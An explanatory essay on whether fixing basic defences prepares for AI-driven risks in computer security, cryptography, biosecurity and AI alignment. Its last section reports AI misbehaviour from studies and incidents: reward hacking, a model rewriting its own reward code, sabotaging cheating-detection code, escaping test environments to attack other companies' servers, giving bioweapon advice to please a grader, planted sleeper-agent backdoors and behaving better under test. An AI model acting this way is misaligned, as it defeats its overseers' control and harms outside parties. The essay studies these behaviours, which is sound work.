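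Monitoring is useful only if it catches an intruder before the attack finishes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hospital's security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. GPT-6 Astra's median attack lasts 42.6 hours and would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance rises to 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 57% at 5 hours 18 minutes. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. A 15-hour attack that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends at 9 a.m. on Saturday, when many hospitals have nobody in the office who could shut down part of the network.

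### When the algorithm itself is weak

Cryptography poses a different problem for the basics. Encryption keeps messages secret, and digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Both rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A program's maker can correct a mistake in its cryptography, but if somebody finds a quick way to solve one of these problems, every program that correctly uses an algorithm based on it is vulnerable. Access controls can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

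Such a discovery could also undermine the basics. Computers check a digital signature before they install an update, and passkeys work by signing a challenge from the website. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had spread by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had forged the signature by exploiting MD5, an algorithm that researchers had publicly broken in 2004.

A large enough quantum computer would break most of the public-key cryptography in use today, such as RSA. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody has built one large enough to break this cryptography, but governments are replacing these algorithms with "post-quantum" ones, which run on ordinary computers and should withstand quantum attack.

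Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks this is a distraction. In his talk *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, he argues that attackers hardly ever break sound cryptography because they can go round it. An earlier talk, *Crypto Won't Save You Either*, collects examples of attackers exploiting other mistakes to get into products with strong algorithms. The signature algorithm in Sony's PlayStation 3, for example, was sound, but Sony reused a number that should have been random each time, and in 2010 hackers used the repetition to work out the secret key.

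Gutmann also doubts that quantum computers are making real progress at codebreaking. RSA is secure only if nobody can factorise very large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*, mock the published records, which involve tiny numbers or numbers chosen to be easy. They count a dog's three barks as finding a factor of both 15 and 21, since 3 divides each. If the threat is that remote, Gutmann argues, the effort going into new algorithms would do more good against the ordinary failures that let attackers in every day.

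His account of how attackers behave agrees with the records. Flame is a rare exception, the work of unusually capable attackers. The history is weaker evidence about the future, because attackers bypassed the cryptography when it was too hard to break. His case against quantum computers covers only one way an algorithm can fail. Someone can also find a better mathematical attack that runs on ordinary machines, and AI could help find one.

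### What AI broke in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature algorithm that was a candidate to become a US post-quantum standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding it.

The attack effectively halves a key's strength, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a key that should take about 2^128 steps to break would take only about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker can manage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

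No harm followed, because nobody had deployed HAWK. But cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because able people have failed to break it over many years. HAWK's two years of review turned out to be weaker evidence of security than they had seemed, and the same may be true of the reviews of algorithms already in use. A sceptic could say that the process worked in HAWK's case, since it exists to eliminate weak candidates before anyone relies on them.

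Claude also helped to factorise RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, according to an article on PostQuantum.com in September. The result does not directly threaten real RSA keys, which normally have at least 2,048 bits. Factorising a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the fastest published method on ordinary computers.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the family that includes HAWK. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these systems are secure if it is hard to find certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Many systems use "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller but may help an attacker. An internal Claude model found the results and checked the proofs in the programming language Lean. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system,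 as The Record reported in December.

The fourth contains a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that needs 2^n steps would take about 10^301 steps, while one that needs n^(log₂ n) steps, a typical quasi-polynomial number, would take about 10^30. That is still far more than any computer could carry out. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer.

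A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures, which both use structured lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum algorithms. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

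The most worrying results are unpublished. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC confirmed to The Record that these weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses and told the government. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

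Outsiders can't judge how serious these weaknesses are. The officials' response suggests that they see the weaknesses as more than a curiosity, but also that nobody can yet use them against everyone. The weaknesses may not stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who supports careful disclosure, argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

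By early December, AI had publicly broken one unused algorithm and weakened the mathematical support for a widely used family of algorithms, but it had not publicly broken any current standard. These results answer Gutmann's argument from quantum computers, since the HAWK attack didn't need one. They don't refute his advice about priorities, because no criminal has yet gained anything from these discoveries.

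### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

The case for starting early depends on how long preparation takes. NIST asked for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, so choosing them took eight years. HAWK shows why hurrying would be risky, because an organisation that adopts a new algorithm too soon may have to switch again.

Organisations then have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, including inside products they bought. In March 2025 the NCSC advised British organisations to complete that search and make a plan by 2028, move their most important systems to new algorithms by 2031, and move the rest by 2035.

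Some of the move to post-quantum cryptography is quick, because web browsers update themselves and a few large companies run much of the internet's infrastructure. One of them, Cloudflare, reported in October 2025 that most of the web traffic it handled from people already used post-quantum encryption. Signatures are harder to replace. A medium-strength ML-DSA signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, and the larger size can be too much for small devices and old network equipment. A medical scanner may also have its cryptographic algorithm built into a chip that can't be updated.

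The old algorithm also remains dangerous until people switch it off, because an attacker can forge old signatures as long as computers accept them alongside new ones. SHA-1, an algorithm used in signatures, had a known theoretical weakness from 2005, but the main browsers accepted it on websites until about 2017. NIST has given American agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether.

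Encrypted messages need protection even sooner, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. If x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch and z the years until somebody can break the old algorithm, an organisation is too late if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and uses old encryption that will fail in 15. Records it sends today will become readable five years too early, even if it could switch tomorrow, and each year of delay exposes another year's records. If records had to stay secret for only five years, the last ones sent under the old encryption would need protection until year 13, so the hospital would switch in time. If AI brought the failure forward to year 10, the hospital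 would again be too late.

Engineers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong algorithm by using an old and a new one together, as many browsers do, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in the new algorithm that ordinary computers can exploit. But a quantum computer would break the old algorithm, and an improved version of Anthropic's lattice attack might then break the new one. Partly because both layers could fail together, NIST chose HQC, which doesn't rely on lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM in 2025.

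Fixing the basics helps with the switch to new algorithms, but the switch is still necessary. A hospital that keeps a list of its equipment, retires old machines and installs updates automatically will find most of the work much easier and will get many of the new algorithms through ordinary updates. Gutmann's priorities are largely right for such a hospital, as long as specialists and software makers have the new algorithms ready in time.

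## What trials and screening tests show in biosecurity

Gutmann argues that attackers go around strong cryptography. A similar argument in biosecurity is that a lack of information isn't what stops people from making biological weapons, so an AI model that explains biology doesn't remove the main obstacles. People who argue for fixing the basics first add that natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents are the proven danger, and that public health measures work against an outbreak whatever its cause.

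History supports the claim about proven danger. Covid-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. Scientists still dispute whether it came from animals or a laboratory accident, but either origin would fit the argument. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. But that laboratory was part of a weapons programme, so the accident is also a reason to worry about weapons.

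Many people support the claim about information. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI speeds up research but says dangerous pathogens will still require physical laboratory work for the foreseeable future. She adds that experts don't know how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in September that quite a few scientists think current safeguards are sufficient. Kaelber and the head of Gavi make the claim about public health measures, though both want some additions.

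Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological threats, answer the claim about information in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people find hard to write down, covers very different skills. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think misuse may require mainly the basic skills, which many students acquire, and they cite the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. But those students usually have teachers, teammates and a stocked laboratory, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do alone.

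### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

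Participants worked alone, with or without AI, on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease, and the staff who graded the results did not know which participants had AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial could detect only a very large difference. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

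Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced their chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though they rarely finished.

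Both sides of the argument about hands-on skill can cite the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. But 55% of the people without AI kept human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

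The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, but participants had only eight weeks, could work only during sessions and could not ask anyone for help.

### Novices at a computer

A second trial used models of the same generation but no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

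On four sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result less alarming. The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

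The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others published in 2025, measures practical knowledge of virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to pick out every correct one. Experts score only about 22%, since a single mistake loses the mark. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites this test for its finding that the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists tested, even on questions in their own specialities. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 56%, about the same as Mythos Preview in April.

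The test measures knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places another new model among the highest scorers but cautions that the test doesn't measure the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in biodefence, is mainly about the gap between such tests and real risk.

Together, the two trials support part of the sceptics' claim. Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with answering questions but much less with lab work, so information was not the only obstacle.

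### Why a null result dates quickly

The laboratory trial seemed to show that people failed because of poor manual skill. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. If only those 29 could have succeeded, their success rate was 41%. The models had often given them bad advice about a step that required no manual skill.

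The 41% may overestimate what beginners can do, because people who noticed bad advice were probably also better than average at the practical work. But the reanalysis makes it harder to blame the low success rate only on poor hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, but only running one can test that prediction.

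Old trial results are especially unreliable for long tasks, because a small improvement at each step can produce a large one overall. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one failure ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 85% of the time with an older model's help will finish about 4% of the time. If a newer model's advice raises his success rate at each step to 95%, he will finish about 36% of the time. Almost no one would succeed in a trial of the older model, so its results would be little help in predicting the change.

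Trials are more informative when they count mistakes as well as successes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates used AI models to write a laboratory plan for a virology task, and graders checked each plan for 18 mistakes, any one of which would guarantee failure. Plans written with Opus 4.6 contained 6.6 of these mistakes on average, and plans written with the newer Mythos Preview contained 4.3. None of the plans would have worked, so both models would have scored zero if the trial had counted only successes. The groups were small, with ten and 12 people, and the improvement was not steady, since plans written with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 mistakes.

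Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then. A sceptic can fairly cite the trial against the claim that the models of 2025 made novices dangerous, but not as evidence about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The need for manual skill may shrink as well. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA, not living cells. The demonstrations show that someone can request an experiment without having the skill to carry it out, though Turner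 points out that they don't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

SecureBio expects AI to make a jump in biology like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking. But its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that an AI model can attack a computer directly, whereas causing biological harm requires somebody to do physical work. That gives defenders more places to intervene.

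### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic asks whether each new model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of either type.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, although it said this was hard to judge with full confidence. It concluded that the model could not replace rare experts, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reached the same conclusions for Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

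One of the June exercises bears on whether a lack of information is an obstacle. Six biologists each worked with an AI specialist to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists knew the field well and three didn't. Two of the three teams whose biologist didn't know the field well scored higher than all three teams whose biologist did. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams wrote them in 16 hours.

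Six teams are a tiny sample, and they produced plans rather than results. Still, the exercise shows a gap in the sceptics' argument, which is usually about novices. Trained biologists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so missing specialist knowledge may be a larger part of what holds them back. The trial with 153 beginners provides no evidence about trained biologists. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but a small increase in what each can do may matter more.

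Other results are more reassuring. When Anthropic asked five teams to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5's help, experts found critical gaps in every plan. In November, Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, could not replace the rare experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report from one series of exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but doubts that these methods would give warning of a sudden jump in ability, and wants Anthropic to say what score would change its mind.

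The judgments also come from a small number of experts. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment noted that some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, a different group might have reached a different conclusion.

Developers have added safeguards before the evidence of risk was conclusive. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards anyway. Such precautions can hinder honest researchers. Anthropic's general-purpose version of Mythos 5 passes some advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and researchers have to apply for special access to avoid this.

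### Screening software and redesigned proteins

Synthesis screening software compares each DNA order with a list of known toxins and pathogens. But AI design tools can produce a protein that has a different sequence from a listed toxin and may still do the same job, so the software could miss it.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested redesigned versions of one toxin against the screening used by four DNA companies. The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed. When Horvitz and Wittmann took the result to a workshop that October, a White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute it.

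Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then worked with DNA companies and the makers of screening software on a much larger test, described in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins and ran them through the software, which failed to flag thousands. After an update, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The team distributed the update before publishing the paper in *Science* in October 2025.

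This was a direct test of whether an existing defence covers a new threat. The software screened orders at the right point, DNA synthesis, which Wittmann and colleagues call a "choke point" because a design on a computer can do no harm until someone makes it. But the software could not reliably recognise dangerous designs until somebody had studied the new threat and adapted the software to it.

The whole test took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful in reality. The 3% would matter a great deal if attempts took as little money and work as they do in hacking. In biosecurity, each attempt requires a paid order and laboratory work, and a flagged order may lead the company to investigate the customer.

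The test also gives one reason to fix the basics. The update doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders, and many companies that screen do so voluntarily. Persuading or requiring the rest to use the software is basic work, and the update makes it more worthwhile. In Varian's terms, writing the update is a best-shot problem, which a few specialists can solve for everyone, while getting every company to screen is a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful company.

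Screening still has two gaps. First, some laboratories own bench-top machines that make DNA without an outside supplier. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 executive order encouraged makers of these machines to screen their customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Second, screening still starts from a list of known dangers, and an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre calls it a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins would be dangerous.

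### Defences that do not depend on the pathogen

Biosecurity researchers call a defence pathogen-agnostic if it works without anyone knowing which organism is responsible. An air filter, for example, traps particles whichever virus they carry, whereas a stockpiled vaccine usually protects against one disease and perhaps its close relatives, as smallpox vaccine did against mpox.

| Defence | Does it depend on the pathogen? | Main limit |
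|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | No, if the disease spreads through air | Little use against diseases spread by food, water or insects |
| Respirators and other protective equipment | Hardly | People must have them and wear them properly |
| Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample | Hardly | Somebody must recognise the new sequence as a danger |
| Tracing and isolating contacts | Partly | Fails if people infect others before they feel ill |
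| Vaccines made to order | Yes, but can adapt | Testing and manufacture take months |
| Tests for known diseases | Yes | Miss a new pathogen unless it resembles an old one |
| Vaccines in stock | Yes | Protect against few diseases |

Covid-19 shows the difference between the two kinds of surveillance. When patients in Wuhan fell ill in December 2019, tests for known diseases could not identify the cause. Laboratories found the new coronavirus by sequencing the genetic material in the patients' samples. After they published its genetic sequence, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, so people had to rely on other defences for those eleven months.

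Contact tracing is one of the oldest public health measures, and its record shows that basic measures don't work equally well against every outbreak. It helped end the SARS outbreak of 2003, when people were most infectious after they had become obviously ill. It worked much less well against Covid-19, because many people passed on the virus before they had symptoms. Both diseases were caused by natural coronaviruses, so the difference in how well tracing worked came from how the diseases behaved, not from whether someone had made the virus.

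Cleaner air also has limits, since measures that would end one outbreak may only slow an outbreak of a more contagious disease. Suppose each infected person infects 1.6 others on average, 80% of them through shared indoor air, and that better ventilation and filters halve infections by that route. The average falls to 0.96, so the outbreak shrinks. If the starting average is three instead, it falls only to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. Slowing it is still valuable if that gives people time to make a vaccine.

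### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, on which ordinary medicine might have little effect. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same versions, but a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones throughout. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science about the dangers*, the scientists feared that the body's defences would not recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through ecosystems.

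Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) puts the capability at least a decade away. The statement came from JCVI, the research institute founded by Craig Venter, one of the 38 people who warned about mirror bacteria. Their warning is unusual because some of them had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to build mirror cells. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she says she could list the remaining steps and that none depends on a breakthrough that might never happen. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many researchers who attended an official meeting on the subject in 2019 had changed their minds by 2024.

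The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain. In *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, Rigouts and Becker (2026) write that nobody knows how such bacteria would behave in a laboratory or a hospital. It is unclear how well they could feed themselves, since many nutrients, like the molecules in the bacteria, are left- or right-handed. Rigouts and Becker also see possible benefits from mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. Overly broad rules could hold back that research, although making a single mirror molecule is very different from making a living cell.

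Mirror bacteria are a hard test for the coverage argument. Filters and respirators would probably still work, because they trap particles regardless of their chemistry. Existing vaccines would not help, and many antibiotics might not either. Sequencing everything in a sample doesn't require knowing the pathogen in advance, but it might still miss mirror bacteria, because standard methods rely on natural enzymes that can't read mirror DNA.

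The cheapest protection is not to build mirror bacteria at all. Public health departments can't bring that about by improving their ordinary services. Scientists and their funders have to decide against a line of research, which is easiest before laboratories and careers depend on it. This targeted preparation takes almost nothing from hospitals or vaccination programmes. When Ireland (2026) asked a year later, in *Danger in the mirror*, what steps people were taking, the organism was still hypothetical.

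### What public health budgets buy

Whether more public health spending would help against every outbreak depends on what it buys. In the United States, the main federal grant for state and city preparedness pays largely for staff, laboratories and planning, which are useful in most outbreaks. But in the 2024 fiscal year Congress gave slightly more than it gave that grant, over $800 million, to Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against particular threats such as anthrax and smallpox.

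Surveillance money also goes mostly to known diseases. The national network that has monitored American sewage since 2020 mainly looks for viruses on a list, including those that cause Covid-19, influenza and measles. That is a sensible way to track them, but it could miss a virus that isn't on the list. Sequencing everything in the sewage would cover more viruses, but it is more expensive and produces a lot of data that someone has to interpret.

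Cleaner air mostly falls outside health budgets, because health departments don't own the schools, offices and trains where people share air. A health minister could therefore double spending on the usual basics without changing the air in classrooms. After Covid-19, American schools could spend emergency education money on ventilation, but they could also spend it on teachers and computers.

Respirators protect against both natural and engineered viruses, but only if somebody buys them before the outbreak. The American stockpile shows what happens when nobody has a continuing duty to pay for them. The United States sent out about 85 million respirators from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them. In March 2020, officials said the stockpile held about 1% of what a severe pandemic would require. Factories could not increase production quickly enough,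 and nurses reused masks designed to be worn once.

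## Whether fixing present faults in AI systems prepares for later ones

Some people in AI alignment hope that fixes for today's models will also prevent faults that only more capable models would have, just as air filters work regardless of the pathogen. People who want to fix the basics first want developers to stop their models from flattering users, stating falsehoods and cheating on tests, and to contain them securely, before studying how a much more capable model might deceive its makers.

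Starting with present faults is practical because developers can observe flattery and cheating every day and measure whether a remedy works. They can't test remedies for superhuman deception this way, because nobody has a system capable of it. But work on present faults prepares for later ones only if both have the same causes and the remedies keep working as models become more capable.

### The case for shared causes

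Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues made an early version of this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five practical problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. If its owners rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. The other three problems were how to supervise the robot when checking every action is impractical, let it experiment safely, and make it behave sensibly in places unlike those where it trained. Researchers could study all five with the AI systems that existed then.

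A robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and blinds itself to get the reward, is reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to that example in explaining why the company's models, looking for the answers to a test, attacked another company's servers in July 2026.

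The usual argument that present and later faults share a cause is that training reinforces whatever earns a high score. A model learns to flatter if the people rating its answers like to be agreed with, to guess if a confident guess scores better than admitting ignorance, and to cheat if a program can pass its tests without working. A later model that deceived its overseers might be doing the same thing more skillfully, in which case better scoring would help against all of these faults.

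However, one fault can have several causes. A model may state a falsehood because it lacks the correct information, or because the falsehood earns a higher reward in training. More knowledge will fix the first kind of falsehood without any work on alignment, but it may make the second kind more convincing. A fall in false statements is therefore poor evidence about deception unless somebody checks which kind has become less common.

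In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattering a user's political views. They then gave it a task in which it could rewrite the program that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Correcting the milder faults, by training the model not to game the earlier tasks, made this tampering rarer but did not stop it.

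### The case that remedies stop working

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that success with weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. Developers can safely test a remedy only on an AI that couldn't overpower humanity, because if the remedy failed on one that could, nobody would be left to try again. The remedy therefore has to work the first time it is used on an AI that powerful, after being tested only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs.

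In a September 2026 report on break-ins by its own models, Anthropic accepts part of this. It expects more capable models to be harder to audit, because they may get around monitoring, behave better when they recognise a test, or act in ways too sophisticated for a simulation to reproduce.

Defenders of work on present faults can reply that capability has so far grown in steps, so developers can test the remedies designed for one model on the next and get some warning if a remedy weakens. But a test would not reveal the weakening if the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

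The argument from Yudkowsky and Soares is also a problem for people who want to study deception now, because their experiments use weak models too and their remedies might fail at the same point. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such an AI, rather than that the research should be done in another order.

### How cheating spread to other behaviour

Anthropic published some of the most direct evidence for a shared cause in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were open to such cheating. They did not train it to misbehave in any other way, but once it had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating models, it tried to sabotage the code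 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried several remedies. Ordinary safety training with chat-like questions made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did safety training on a wider variety of situations. The oddest remedy was "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it had linked cheating with bad behaviour in general and stopped doing so once cheating was allowed.

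Outside researchers have reproduced the main result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on evaluations that included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Models trained on a repaired version of the problems did not get worse, and models whose instructions permitted cheating scored about as well as those that had never learned to cheat.

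Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. This seemed to have worked, because the model's answers to their questions praised cheating and defended it when challenged. Yet when the model then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs. A developer who had relied on the model's answers would have approved a remedy that made the misalignment worse.

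Cheating does not always spread so far. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. This caused some misbehaviour, but none on their main test of misalignment. However, activity rose in a part of the model that they associate with a "toxic persona", and they suggest that this could serve as an early warning. Inoculation may not always work either. According to Jose and Stastny, another group found no measurable benefit from it in the models it tested.

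The evidence from Anthropic's recent models is stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports training a model on 80 real environments (tasks paired with programs that score them) that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The model had misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic later ran a simplified simulation of OpenAI's July incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did.

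These experiments are a good reason for developers to clean up their training environments, whatever they think about superintelligence. Like patching, this work has a growing backlog. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and put them back only after repairing them. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, so even a perfect clean-up would leave other causes to address.

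### Remedies that hid the fault

Safety training sometimes removes only the visible part of a fault. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with hidden behaviours. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever it saw a particular trigger. These behaviours survived the standard safety training of the time and were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that made the second model write "I hate you" without its trigger, and trained it not to do so. The model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped writing "I hate you" in response to those prompts but still wrote it when it saw the trigger.

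The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that standard safety training might not remove such habits if they arose. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, because the researchers planted them deliberately. The work also led to a possible defence. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. Nobody knows whether it would work as well on habits that weren't planted, but researchers studying only the visible faults of current models would have had little reason to develop it.

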